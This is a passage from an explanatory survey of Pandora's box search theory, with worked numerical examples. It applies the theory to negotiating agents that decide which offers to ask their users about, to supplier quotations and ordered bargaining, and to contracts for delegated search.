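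Inspections can also share costs, as when one trip covers two factories in the same town. Beyhaghi and Cai report that some fixed order is still optimal if each extra inspection costs less the more the company has already made. But finding even a nearly optimal plan can take an impractical number of calculations.

### Caps, lost recall, parallel checks and risk

When the number of checks is limited, a partner's place in the order depends on who else the company could check instead. Weitzman suggested choosing the best list of the permitted length and applying the rule to that list. This shortcut is reasonable but not always optimal. With two checks among the three partners, the best list is B and A, but the company does slightly better by starting with C and letting the result decide the second check. When the limit is low, the company can find the best plan by working backwards through all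 of them. Beyhaghi and Cai mention that Chen and colleagues, studying buyers who investigate suppliers' costs, found conditions under which the rule stays optimal despite such a limit.

Without recall, the company cannot return to an earlier offer, so it compares each offer with what it expects from continuing, after costs. In the three-partner example it still checks B, then C, then A, but it accepts C at anything above 5.5 instead of 6. The plan is worth 6.547, compared with 6.556 with recall, and the loss is small because A is a dependable last option. In general, some fixed order is still optimal, and Beyhaghi and Cai describe fast methods that come as close to the best plan as the searcher likes. A simple threshold earns at least half of the optimum even if someone else chooses the order.

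If the company has to order all its samples at once, it chooses only which partners to check. For the three partners, the best choice is to check them all, which is worth 6.19, so being able to wait for each result is worth about 0.37. If waiting is expensive, a company may do better by running some checks in parallel. Weitzman thought parallel search was very hard to model well, but he still expected something like his rule to remain part of the best plan.

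If the company is risk-averse about its final wealth, the money it has already spent affects how much risk it will take, so it can no longer ignore sunk costs. The accounting proof also fails, because it adds up average payoffs and average costs separately.

The case is easier when the searcher is cautious only about the payoff and her costs are separate from it, such as her time. Olszewski and Weber's formula covers this case, so she can replace each payoff with its value to her and follow the rule. Suppose that each unit of payoff above 7 is worth only half a unit to her. Partner B's 12 is then worth 9.5, and the indices become 6.3 for C, 6 for A and 5.5 for B. The long shot, B, drops from first place to last, which fits Weitzman's remark that a risk-averse searcher moves towards safer options.

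### Conditions and replacements

| Condition | What fails without it | What replaces the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs are independent | The odds change with each result, and a check can be worth paying for only as news | Indices recalculated after each check, with a loose guarantee for low prices (Gergatsouli and Tzamos) and none for high payoffs |
| The searcher knows the odds | The first indices go out of date as she learns about similar boxes | Updated indices, which are optimal if good news is never too good (Adam) |
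| The searcher knows the odds, and searches many times | She has no indices to start with | Indices predicted from each box's features (Atsidakou and colleagues) |
| The searcher can put some odds on each box | She can't calculate an index | A partly random search in blocks, cheapest first (*Pandora's Box Reopened*) |
| Only the chosen box pays | The index leaves out earnings from the other boxes | An adjusted index, if each box's earnings depend only on its own payoff (Olszewski and Weber) |
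| The search ends in a single deal | Earning and learning happen together | The Gittins index, if switching is free and there is no fixed end |
| One inspection reveals everything | A single index ignores the chance to stop halfway | An index for each stage, which is optimal if the searcher must finish all stages (Zhang) |
| There is no limit on the number of checks | The best order depends on which boxes compete for the same check | Working backwards, or the rule applied to the best short list |
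| The searcher has recall | She can't keep an offer while she looks further | Lower standards for accepting, in a fixed order |
| She makes one check at a time | There is no order to choose | A comparison of whole sets of boxes |
| She is risk-neutral | Past costs matter, and the rule ranks long shots too high | The rule with adjusted payoffs, if the costs are separate from the payoff |

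## How does a negotiating agent use the rule to question its own user?

A negotiation over price, delivery date and warranty can have hundreds of possible outcomes, and few users would want to score them all before their agent starts to bargain. The agent can ask about particular deals during the talks, but each question bothers the user, so the agent has to decide which deals to ask about and when to stop.

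Computer scientists call this problem preference elicitation. In 2015 Baarslag and Gerding showed that Pandora's rule solves one version of it exactly.

### What an offer is worth

Their agent starts with a rough idea of the user's preferences. The utility *U* is a score from 0 to 1 for how good a deal would be for the user. For each possible offer, the agent has a range of values for *U*, the probability of each value, and an estimate, *p*, of the chance that the other side would accept. Baarslag and Gerding take these estimates as given and suggest that they could come from earlier negotiations or averages over many people.

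The agent can ask the user about an offer to learn the offer's exact utility, at a cost *c* measured on the same scale as utility. The user gets the utility of the deal, or the fallback if there is no deal, minus the cost of every question.

If the agent sends an offer and the other side accepts, the user gets *U*. If the other side refuses, the talks continue, and the agent expects a payoff of α from the rest of them. Sending the offer is therefore worth

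pU + (1 − p)α.

Suppose one offer has a utility of 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, and another has a utility of 0.6 and an 80 per cent chance. If α, the utility the agent expects after a rejection, is 0.7, sending the ambitious offer is worth 0.74 and the modest one 0.62. If α is 0.2, they are worth 0.34 and 0.52. The agent therefore makes ambitious offers while it still expects a good deal later, and safer ones as the deadline approaches.

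Calculating α exactly would require working backwards through every way the talks might go, so Baarslag and Gerding's agent takes α from a preset schedule, which usually falls towards the fallback value as the deadline approaches.

### From offers to boxes

Each offer the agent has not asked its user about is a closed box. Its payoff is pU + (1 − p)α, and its inspection cost is the bother of asking the user. Offers the agent has already asked about are open boxes. The fallback is also an open box, because the agent can always break off the talks.

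The index *z* of a closed box solves the usual equation with this payoff in it:

c = E[max(0, pU + (1 − p)α − z)].

To see what the chance of acceptance does, write *z* as pt + (1 − p)α, where *t* is a cutoff for the utility itself. The equation then becomes

c/p = E[max(0, U − t)].

The agent can treat a question about an offer as if it cost c/p, where c is the question's actual cost and p is the probability that the other side will accept the offer. If that probability is one in four, the question in effect costs four times as much as the same question about an offer the other side has already made.

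In each round of the negotiation, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It updates its estimate of *p* for every offer, based on what the other side has proposed and refused.
2. It calculates the index of every offer it has not asked about, and the value of the best offer it has asked about, counting the fallback.
3. If the highest index is above that value, it asks the user about that offer and updates the best value. It repeats this step until no index is higher.
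4. It then acts on the best offer it knows. It accepts the offer if the other side proposed it, breaks off if the fallback is best, and otherwise sends the offer.

The agent needs to sort the indices only once per round. NegMAS, a software library for automated negotiation, includes a version of the method.

### Alice's software

In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for a user called Alice. The supplier has proposed two deals, offers 1 and 2. The agent could propose a third, which the supplier would accept with probability one half. Each question to Alice costs 0.2, and going without the software is worth 0.2. The talks are nearly over, so α is also 0.2.

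| Offer | Utility to Alice | Chance of acceptance | Payoff in the box | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Already proposed | 0 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Anything from 0.4 to 0.6 | Already proposed | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Anything from 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.325 |

Every value within a range is equally likely, so the formula for evenly spread payoffs gives offer 1 an index of 1 − √(2 × 0.2). For the other two offers, the cost of asking is so high that the index is the average payoff minus that cost.

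The agent asks about offer 1 first. If its utility is above 0.325, the agent accepts it. This happens with probability 0.675, and the average utility is then 0.6625. Otherwise the agent asks about offer 3 and sends it, for an average of 0.525 minus the 0.2 cost of the question. The whole plan is worth

0.675 × 0.6625 + 0.325 × 0.325 − 0.2 ≈ 0.353.

Starting with offer 3 would be worth 0.325, starting with offer 2 0.3, and breaking off at once 0.2. Although offers 1 and 2 have the same average utility, the agent asks about offer 1 first because only offer 1 might turn out to be very good.

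The agent sends offer 3 whatever Alice answers to the second question. It asks only because Baarslag and Gerding do not let it send or accept an offer without knowing the offer's exact utility.

### What the ban on unvalued offers costs

Baarslag and Gerding's reason for the ban is that an offer the agent has not asked about might be worse than the fallback. That could happen with offer 1, but offers 2 and 3 are always worth more than 0.2 to Alice.

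If the agent could send offer 3 without asking, the plan would be worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525, so the ban lowers Alice's expected payoff by about 0.17, or a third. This is the problem of optional inspection again. The backup values of the three offers are 0.63, 0.7 and 0.725, all well above their indices, so no question is worth asking. If the agent asked about offer 1 and then fell back on sending offer 3 unseen, the plan would be worth only 0.438. Asking about offer 1 would be worthwhile only if the question's cost were below about 0.11.

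The ban makes more sense when many offers could be disastrous for the user, or when the user would not trust an agent that commits them to deals they have not considered. Even then, the agent could limit the ban to offers that might be worse than the fallback.

### How the rule did in simulations

Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios, each with ten possible offers, and ran every scenario ten times. The agent had 10 or 100 rounds to reach a deal, the fallback was worth 0.25, and the cost of a question ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The simulated opponent had a fixed list of acceptable offers, which the agent did not know.

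They compared the rule with four other ways of choosing questions:

- asking about one random offer in each round
- asking about every offer
- asking about the offers with the highest expected value minus cost
- doing the same, but also asking about every offer that the other side proposes

An upper bound comes from an agent that knows in advance which offers the opponent would accept but is still penalized for its questions.

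Pandora's rule did significantly better than all four alternatives at costs between 0.1 and 0.7, and it came close to the upper bound. When questions cost nothing, it matched asking about everything, as it should. At costs above about 0.65, it asked nothing and broke off the talks, leaving the user with the fallback of 0.25. Asking about everything did well at low costs, but as costs rose, the total soon exceeded the value of any possible deal. The two methods based on expected value came second, and they made the same mistake as a company that checks its safest supplier first.

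Baarslag and Gerding also varied α. In one version it was always zero, so the agent considered only the current round. In the others it fell towards the fallback over time, either early, steadily or late. By their formula, α falls earliest in the version they call "Boulware", a negotiators' word for holding out until the end, so the labels may be the wrong way round. This has little effect on the conclusions, because the versions differed only slightly.

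The simulations favoured the rule in two ways. First, the agent's estimates were correct, because the program drew the user's utilities and the opponent's list from the same probabilities that the agent used. The results therefore show how well the rule works with good estimates, but not how much worse it performs with bad ones.

Second, every method in the comparison was barred from sending an offer without first asking the user its value. When the utilities are evenly spread, as in the plotted results, about 70 per cent of scenarios contain at least one offer whose chance of acceptance times its average utility is above 0.5. Sending that offer without asking anything would be worth more than twice the fallback. At high costs, then, the agent breaks off mainly because of this ban, not because the user has nothing to gain from the talks.

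### What the optimality proof covers

Baarslag and Gerding proved that no other way of choosing questions has a higher expected value, given the estimates of *p* and *U* and the value of α. The proof does not cover the negotiation as a whole, because α comes from a schedule rather than from the agent's actual prospects.

The difference matters most when there is time to send several offers. Suppose two rounds are left, the fallback is 0.2, and the agent knows of an offer with utility 0.8 and a 50 per cent chance of acceptance. With α at 0.2, sending it is worth 0.5. If the agent learned that another offer was just as good, it could send the second after a refusal of the first, and together they would be worth 0.65. But Pandora's rule counts only the best offer, so it gives the second no value. An accurate α would rise as the agent learned about more good offers, but the schedule sets α by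 the round alone.

The rule also requires that the utilities of different offers are independent and that the user can give an exact value. The methods that followed in 2017 and 2019 were mostly designed to remove the need for exact values.

### Asking for less than the exact value

In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) objected that the earlier method handles only questions that fully reveal an offer's utility, and that its agent cannot negotiate with offers whose utility is still uncertain. Their agent asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an offer is worth more than 0.7 to the user. It can also send an offer it has never asked about, which it judges by its average utility.

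Before asking anything, the agent plans which offers to send, in order, in case the other side keeps refusing. Suppose it will send offers *x* and *y*, with average utilities U_x and U_y and acceptance chances p_x and p_y, and that the fallback is zero. Sending *x* first is worth p_x·U_x + (1 − p_x)·p_y·U_y. Subtracting the value of the opposite order leaves

p_x·p_y·(U_x − U_y).

Of two offers, the agent should send the one with the higher average utility first, however likely each is to be accepted, because a refusal only uses up a round. When there are fewer rounds than offers, the agent builds its plan by repeatedly adding the offer that raises the plan's value most. Baarslag and Kaisers proved that this method gives the best plan.

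A question's value of information is then the average value of the best plan after the answer, minus the value of the best plan now. The agent asks the question whose value of information exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, the agent starts sending offers.

In one example, a household's energy agent can offer a neighbour two deals, making the second offer only if the neighbour refuses the first. Deal *x* has a known utility of 0.7, while deal *y* is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The neighbour would accept either one with probability 0.8. Since *y* is worth 0.75 on average, the agent plans to offer it first, but it can ask its user whether *y* is worth more than 0.75. A yes leaves the plan unchanged. After a no, *y* is worth 0.625 on average, so the agent offers *x* first and gains an expected 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.048. The answer is no half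 the time, so the question is worth 0.024. If *x* were worth 0.6, the question would be worth nothing, because the agent would offer *y* first after either answer.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested their agent on three scenarios from an international competition for negotiating agents. It did better than an agent that asked no questions, and the difference was statistically significant when a question cost less than 6 per cent of the highest possible utility. It also beat agents that asked whichever questions split the remaining possibilities most evenly. Those agents learned a lot about the user, but much of it concerned deals that the other side was unlikely to accept. The test did not include the 2015 method, so it does not show how much the agent gained by asking partial questions instead of asking for exact values.

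The drawback is that the agent evaluates each question as if it were the last, whereas Pandora's rule takes into account every question that might follow. Suppose the agent has a sure deal worth 0.7 and could have another that is worth 1 if the user likes both its colour and its delivery date, and nothing otherwise. The user is equally likely to like or dislike each, independently. Asking about the colour alone is worthless, because even after a yes the second deal is worth only 0.5 on average. But asking about the colour and then, after a yes, about the date has a one in four chance of finding a deal worth 1, for an average gain of 0.075. That is worthwhile if each question reduces the payoff by less than 0.05, yet an agent that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first. Baarslag and Kaisers note that their agent could consider several questions at once, but this would take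 much more computing.

### Choosing the cut-off

*Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) raises a more practical objection to using Pandora's rule. People can rarely state an exact utility, so the agent has to work it out from a series of comparisons. Halving the range from 0 to 1 until it is narrower than 0.01 takes seven yes-or-no answers, but the first answer often shows that the offer is worse than another one, and the remaining six waste the user's time.

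They also pointed out that Baarslag and Kaisers's agent chooses from a fixed list of questions, which may not contain the best one. Their own method chooses from every possible cut-off for every offer. They proved that a question has no value if neither answer would change the offer's place in the agent's plan, so the method needs to examine only the cut-offs that could do so. When all values in a range are equally likely, a simple formula gives the best cut-off.

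In the energy example, a question with cut-off *t* is worth 0.64(t − 0.5)(0.9 − t). This is highest at *t* = 0.7, the utility of deal *x*, so the best question is whether *y* is better than *x*. That question is worth 0.0256, slightly more than the 0.024 for a cut-off of 0.75. Learning the exact utility of *y* would also be worth 0.0256, because the agent only needs to know which deal to offer first. When many offers are close together, learning an exact utility can be worth more than the answer to one cut-off question.

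Mohammad and Nakadai compared their new method with Pandora's rule on ten competition scenarios with 11 to 1,001 possible outcomes, at question costs from 0 to 0.1. The methods based on the value of information gave the user higher utility than Pandora's rule at every cost, and the difference was statistically significant except at costs below 0.01. The new method also beat FastVOI, their faster version of Baarslag and Kaisers's approach, but the improvement was clear only at costs below 0.035, and they describe it as small. In these experiments the agent's beliefs about the opponent were partly wrong, because the opponent accepted only the quarter of outcomes that it valued most and the agent did not know this.

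The other methods generally took more than a thousand times as long as Pandora's rule to choose their questions. In randomly generated scenarios with ten outcomes, every method except random questioning performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the user's preferences perfectly, so the extra computing gained little. The advantage of the newer methods became statistically significant at 100 or more outcomes.

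| | Baarslag and Gerding | Baarslag and Kaisers | Mohammad and Nakadai |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a question reveals | The exact utility of one offer | Any partial information, from a fixed list of questions | Whether one offer is above a cut-off, which the agent chooses |
| Offers the agent can send | Only those it has asked about | Any | Any |
| Questions it looks ahead | All | One | One |
| How it values the rest of the talks | A preset schedule | A plan of offers for the remaining rounds | A plan of offers for the remaining rounds |
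| Growth in computing time | Slightly faster than the number of offers | Number of questions times number of offers | Roughly the square of the number of offers |

With 1,001 outcomes and nine cut-offs for each, Baarslag and Kaisers's agent has 9,009 possible questions and must make a new plan for both answers to each. An agent that has to reply within seconds may therefore do better with Pandora's rule, especially if its user can easily put a number on a deal, for instance because the deals differ mainly in money.

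### When offers share features

In their simplest form, all three methods treat each offer as separate, although most offers share features. If Alice says that she values a long warranty, the agent should raise its estimate for every offer that includes one. Baarslag and Gerding suggested that when offers share features, asking the user how much each issue matters could be more effective, but Pandora's rule cannot handle such questions without some way of valuing them.

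The agent that Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag describe in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (2019) asks the user to compare two deals, then uses the answer to update its beliefs about similar deals. They prefer comparisons because users can rarely put a number on a deal and may give a different number later. Like the 2017 agent, theirs looks only one question ahead.

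The agent can also ask about the issues before the talks begin. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* (2023), assume that a deal's utility is a weighted sum over its issues and that the agent knows the best and worst value of each. The agent might first ask whether the user prefers a deal with the best price and the worst of everything else, or one with the best delivery date and the worst of everything else. If the user prefers the price, the next question compares the best price with the best delivery date and the best warranty together. After each answer, the agent adds the next issue to the side the user liked less. Each answer rules out exactly half of the remaining possibilities, so after four questions about five issues, one sixteenth are left.

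The approach of Magra and colleagues aims to make the agent's model of the user as accurate as possible, whether or not the accuracy improves the deal. Baarslag and Kaisers had found that agents with that aim did worse than one that considered the outcome of the negotiation. Their result is not decisive here, because their agents asked about one offer at a time, while the answer to a question about weights affects how the agent values every offer. But the approach gives the agent no reason to stop asking when the answers no longer matter to the deal, so the number of questions has to be limited in some other way.

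In the 2020 Automated Negotiation League, a competition in which questioning a simulated user lowered an agent's score, one of the finalists used a similar idea without calculating the value of information. Its designers, Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021), explained in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* that the calculation requires an estimate of how the opponent will negotiate, which was nearly impossible to learn in the competition's short negotiations. Instead, for each issue, their agent asked one question about the user's best deal with that issue changed to its worst value. It then asked three more questions about deals it was likely to offer, a number the designers chose without testing.

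### Questions from language-model agents

Language-model agents that book flights or shop for a user face the same choice between asking and acting, usually without an opponent who might refuse. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, imagine the possible answers to a question, and ask it only if the expected improvement is larger than the cost of asking. They compared this method with alternatives that they tuned by hand for each combination of task and cost, such as asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. The method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of the 20 combinations. Unlike a confidence threshold, it takes account of the stakes. In one test, a correct guess of an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, so the same doubt justified more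 questions about the diagnosis.

An agent that works for the same person for months can use an answer more than once. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) covers web agents that count this future use, so an agent booking a hotel may find it worthwhile to ask about seat preferences for a later flight. The paper reports that even for such an agent, leaving out the cost of questions led it to ask 1.79 times as many and lowered its net utility by 0.257. Baarslag and Gerding's index counts only the current negotiation, so it is too low for any question whose answer will be useful again.

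## How does the rule guide the choice of a supplier or bargaining partner?

When a purchasing department needs a standard part, any supplier's will do, so the department mainly wants to minimize the price plus the cost of collecting quotations. Pandora's rule covers this case with its signs reversed.

### Asking for quotations

A new quotation helps only if it is below the best price the buyer already has. A supplier's index is therefore the price *z* that solves

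c = E[max(0, z − price)].

As with the two suppliers that shared a steel mill, the buyer starts with the lowest index and stops when the best price she has found is below every remaining index. If the part is worth *v* to her, her payoff is *v* minus the price, so a supplier with price index *z* has payoff index *v* − *z*, and the lowest price index gives the highest payoff index. Atsidakou and colleagues give the example of a search engine that looks for the cheapest online shop, where each extra shop makes the user wait longer.

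Suppose getting a quotation costs 2 in staff time. Supplier A's price is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120, and supplier B's anything from 90 to 100. For a price spread evenly between *L* and *H*, the equation gives z = L + √(2c(H − L)), provided the result is at most *H*.

| Supplier | Price | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 to 120 | 100 | 92.65 |
| B | 90 to 100 | 95 | 96.32 |

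The buyer asks A for a quotation first, although A's price is 5 higher on average. She accepts A's quotation if it is below 96.32, which happens 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise she also asks B and takes the lower of the two prices. Including the cost of quotations, she pays 95.37 on average, compared with 95.98 if she starts with B, 96.08 if she asks both at once and 97 if she asks only B.

A high price from A does the buyer little harm, because she can turn to B, who never charges more than 100. But asking B costs another 2, so this option is worth less as quotations become more expensive. If each quotation cost 5, both suppliers would have an index of 100. If it cost more, she should ask B first.

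A buyer who already has a supplier can keep buying at that supplier's price. If she now pays 94, she should ask A for a quotation, but she should not ask B, whatever A quotes. If she now pays 92, neither quotation is worth its cost.

### Bargaining with one supplier at a time

In these examples, each supplier's price is fixed before the buyer asks. When they bargain, the price also depends on where the buyer could go next. *Ordered Bargaining* (Raskovich 2006), a discussion paper from the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, works out which supplier such a buyer should approach first.

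His buyer knows what each supplier's product is worth to her and what it costs the supplier to make. The difference is the gain from trade, *W*. She pays *c* to visit a supplier, and then one of them makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer makes it with probability *p*, which measures her bargaining power, and otherwise the supplier does. If the offer is refused, she can never deal with that supplier again, but she can visit another.

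Suppose the part is worth 100 to the buyer and *p* is one half. A nearby supplier makes it for 60 and costs 4 to visit. A distant supplier makes it for 50 but costs 12 to visit.

If the buyer visits the nearby supplier first and gets to make the offer, she offers 60 and the supplier accepts. If the supplier makes the offer, it has to leave her at least as well off as she would be by moving on. Visiting the distant supplier would be worth 0.5 × 50 − 12 = 13 to her, so the nearby supplier asks for 87. The average price is therefore 73.5. Without the distant supplier, the nearby one would ask for 100 and the average price would be 80. Being able to move on saves the buyer 6.5 on average, even though she never visits the distant supplier.

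This plan is worth 22.5 to her after the cost of the visit, while starting with the distant supplier would be worth 21. Raskovich proved that the buyer should always rank suppliers by the score pW − c, which is what a visit would be worth if she had nowhere else to go. The score is 16 for the nearby supplier and 13 for the distant one. Swapping two adjacent suppliers in the order changes her payoff by *p* times the difference between their scores, here 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and leaves the value of every later option unchanged.

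### Where this agrees with the index

Raskovich ranks the suppliers in the same order as Weitzman's index, though he does not use the index. When a supplier makes the offer, the buyer gets only what she would have got by moving on, so each supplier is like a box that pays *W* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The index of such a box is *W* − *c*/*p*, which is 32 for the nearby supplier and 26 for the distant one. The index equals *pW* − *c* divided by *p*, so ranking by either quantity always gives the same order if *p* is the same for every supplier.

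If *p*, the probability that the buyer makes the offer, varies between suppliers, the single-visit score and the index can rank them differently, and the index gives the better order. Suppose each visit costs 1. The first supplier offers a gain of 20 and the buyer makes the offer half the time, while the second offers a gain of 13 and she makes the offer 80 per cent of the time. The single-visit scores are 9 and 9.4, which favour the second supplier, but the indices are 18 and 11.75, which favour the first. Starting with the first supplier is worth 13.7 to her, and starting with the second is worth 11.2.

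Pandora moves down her list when a box disappoints her, while Raskovich's buyer always reaches a deal with the first supplier she visits, and the suppliers further down her list affect only the price.

The buyer's best order can also reduce the total gain to buyer and supplier. In the example, a deal with the distant supplier creates a total gain of 38 after the cost of the visit, and one with the nearby supplier creates 36. The buyer chooses the nearby supplier because she pays the whole cost of the visit but gets only part of the gain. If she got to make the offer less than one time in ten, she would visit neither supplier, even though both deals would be worth making. In the extreme case, which the economist Peter Diamond described in 1971, sellers always name the price after a costly visit, so nobody visits.

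More suppliers make the threat stronger. If all suppliers are identical, the buyer's payoff rises towards the index of a single supplier, W − c/p, as their number grows. This matches Weitzman's interpretation of the index as the value of searching an endless supply of identical boxes.

Mergers between suppliers weaken the buyer's threat to go elsewhere. With three identical suppliers, free visits and *p* at one half, the buyer pays on average the suppliers' cost plus one eighth of the gain from trade. With two suppliers, she pays cost plus a quarter of the gain. (The paper prints these shares as one sixteenth and one eighth, but its formula gives the larger figures.) In the standard model of identical firms that post prices, a merger that reduced three firms to two would leave the price at cost.

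Raskovich's results depend on the buyer losing any offer she refuses, but buyers can often keep one offer open while they ask a rival to beat it. Thomas (2010), in *Equilibrium Behavior in a Model of Multilateral Negotiations*, studied two sellers with private costs who each make an opening offer and can lower it once. The average price in this model is the same as in an auction. A patient buyer can do worse than an impatient one, because sellers who expect her to haggle have less reason to open with their best offer. If she cannot prove what the rival offered, a seller may refuse to go lower.

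### Negotiating with the person who searches

Companies often pay someone else to search for them. A firm may hire a headhunter to interview candidates, or an investor may hire an adviser to examine companies. The two sides then have to agree on which candidates or companies to inspect, in what order, and for what fee.

Sofer, Sarne and Hassidim, in *Negotiation in Exploration-based Environment*, studied negotiation between a client, who gets the value of the chosen candidate, and an expert, who pays for the inspections and does not care which candidate wins. The two take turns making offers. Each round of talks and each inspection takes time, and one deadline covers them all. In one protocol, the two sides agree on the whole search and a single payment before the expert starts. In the other, they agree on one inspection at a time and negotiate again after each result.

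Both protocols lead to the best search possible in the time available. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side as much as that side could get by refusing, and this amount does not depend on which search the offer proposes. The proposer keeps the rest and so gains most by proposing the search with the highest total value. When the client makes the offer, the payment covers the expert's expected inspection costs plus whatever the expert could get by refusing.

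When the two sides negotiate each inspection separately, the proof works backwards from the last round. The proposer in that round keeps the whole gain from the final inspection and so chooses the best one. In each earlier round, the two payoffs add up to the value of the remaining search, so the proposer chooses the inspection that maximizes this total.

Talking still costs something, because it uses up time for inspections. Suppose one candidate is certainly worth 8 and another is worth 5 or 10 with equal probability. Inspections are free, and each inspection and each offer takes one period. With three periods, there is time for one offer and both inspections, and the search is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. If the other side refuses the first offer, there is time for a second offer and only one inspection, so the best the two can do is take the sure 8. (Sofer and colleagues write four periods,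 but their account of the refusal fits three.)

A third offer would leave no time to inspect anyone, so whoever makes the second offer could claim the whole 8. The first proposer therefore has to offer the other side 8 and keeps 1. If inspections took no time, a refusal would not reduce the 9, and the last side to make an offer could claim all of it.

Negotiating each inspection separately takes more time. In another example, there are many candidates, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Inspections are free, but each takes one period, and a round of talks takes ten. The client makes the first offer.

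| Deadline | What they negotiate | Inspections | Total value | Client | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 periods | The whole search | 22 | 0.957 | 0.700 | 0.256 |
| 32 periods | One inspection at a time | 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 31 periods | The whole search | 21 | 0.955 | 0.538 | 0.417 |
| 31 periods | One inspection at a time | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

Agreeing on the whole search at once never gives a lower total payoff, but one side can still prefer the other protocol. With 31 periods, the client does better by negotiating each inspection separately. After one or two refusals, there is time for only one inspection. The client would make that last offer and could claim the full value, so the expert gains nothing by refusing. Negotiating separately also lets the client check that the expert has done each inspection before she agrees to the next.

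When a deadline leaves no time to inspect every candidate, the best search may not follow index order. In an example from Sofer and colleagues with three candidates and time for two inspections, following index order yields a candidate worth 90 on average, while using the first result to choose the second inspection yields 98.3. Both sides would agree on the better plan.

A cheaper inspection can also hurt one side. In one example, cutting the cost of an inspection from 2 to 0 raises the total from 77 to 78 but lowers the client's share from 19 to 18. The saving makes refusing the first offer more attractive to the expert, so the client has to pay more.

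### Paying by results

These agreements work only if the client can check which candidates the expert inspected. Often she sees only the one the expert proposes. In that case, she can pay according to how good that candidate is, and the expert decides how to search.

Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2024), in *Sequential Contracts*, showed that such a contract gives the searcher a Pandora problem of his own. If the client pays t(X) for a result worth *X*, the searcher's boxes contain t(X) instead of *X*, and his index for each one solves

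c = E[max(0, t(X) − z)].

An agent who searches for a client follows Pandora's rule with indices based on his own fees and inspection costs, so he may inspect partners in quite a different order from the one the client would choose. If he earns the same fee for any partner, each partner's index is the fee minus the cost of inspecting that partner. He therefore inspects the partner with the lowest inspection cost and stops.

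Paying a scout a percentage of the deal also changes the order of the checks. Suppose the company with three possible partners hires a scout who pays for the checks and gets half the value of the deal. His indices are 2.88 for C, 2.5 for A and 2 for B, so his order is C, A, B, while the company's own order is B, C, A. Giving the scout half the value has the same effect on the order as doubling every inspection cost, which also put B last. The scout checks C, goes on to A if C is worth less than 5, and never checks B.

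Half is also far more than the company needs to pay. Raising the scout's share helps the company only if it changes what he does, so the best share is always one at which his behaviour changes. Ezra and colleagues use this to find the best share quickly, even when there are many options. Here it is one twelfth, which just covers the cost of checking A. The scout then checks only A, and the company keeps 5.5, compared with 6.556 if it did the search itself.

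*Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2024) describes a contract that avoids this loss when the searcher cares only about his pay and his costs. The client pays him any amount by which the result exceeds the partner's index in the client's own search. The company would pay 4 for a B worth 12, 1 for an A worth 7, and the excess over 7 for C. By the definition of the index, the expected payment for each partner equals the cost of checking that partner.

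The scout then breaks even whichever partner he checks, so he is willing to follow the company's order. He also stops when he finds a partner that pays him something, which is when the company wants him to stop. The company keeps the capped value of the partner it signs with, which averages 6.556. The scout has the same role as the investor in the accounting proof.

| What the scout gets | Partners he checks, in order | What the company keeps |
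|---|---|---|
| Half the value | C, A | 3.38 |
| A fee of 0.45 for any partner | C | 4.55 |
| One twelfth of the value | A | 5.50 |
| The value above the index | B, C, A | 6.56 |
| The value above the index, plus 1 per cent of the rest | B, C, A | 6.49 |

Under Hoefer and colleagues' contract, every order pays the scout the same, so he is willing to follow the company's order but has no reason to prefer it. Adding a small share of the remaining value to his pay, a device that Ezra and colleagues use in one of their proofs, gives him one. With a 1 per cent share, his indices become 0.08 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.06 for A, so he strictly prefers the company's order. The share costs the company only about 0.07.

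Even so, the client needs to know the odds and inspection costs for every partner, and she must be able to measure what the chosen one is worth. She also has to pay different amounts for equally good results. For example, the scout earns 1 for an A worth 7 but nothing for a C worth 7. Paying a percentage is simpler, but Ezra and colleagues built cases in which the best contract earns the client more than the best percentage does, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of options. If the options' results are correlated, no known fast method can guarantee a contract within any fixed factor of the best one.

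Searchers may also have interests of their own. Hoefer and colleagues give the example of an estate agent who earns a commission for selling particular houses. Suppose two houses are each suitable with probability one half, and each inspection costs the agent 1. If suitable, the first house is worth 10 to the client and earns the agent a commission of 4, while the second is worth 16 and earns the agent 3. The agent's indices are 2 and 1, so he starts with the first house, and the client gets 9 on average. A bonus of 1 for selling the second house makes the indices equal. If the agent then starts with the second house, the client gets 10 on average after paying the bonus.

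A client who cannot pay a searcher by results can still decide in advance which results she will accept. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) covers this approach, and Beyhaghi and Cai describe later versions in which the client and the searcher split the inspection costs before the search starts. Without payments or shared costs, the searcher inspects only the options that are worth inspecting for him, so the client may never hear about a promising partner who offers him nothing.

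## What happens when the other side also inspects, sets prices or hides information?

In Weitzman's model, nobody else wants the boxes, and their payoffs and inspection costs stay the same whatever Pandora does. A real supplier may have other buyers, want to vet the buyer in return, charge for a trial or decide how much a factory visit reveals. Once the other parties have made these choices, Pandora's rule is still the searcher's best response, but they can predict that response and take it into account when they choose.

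### Several buyers for one item

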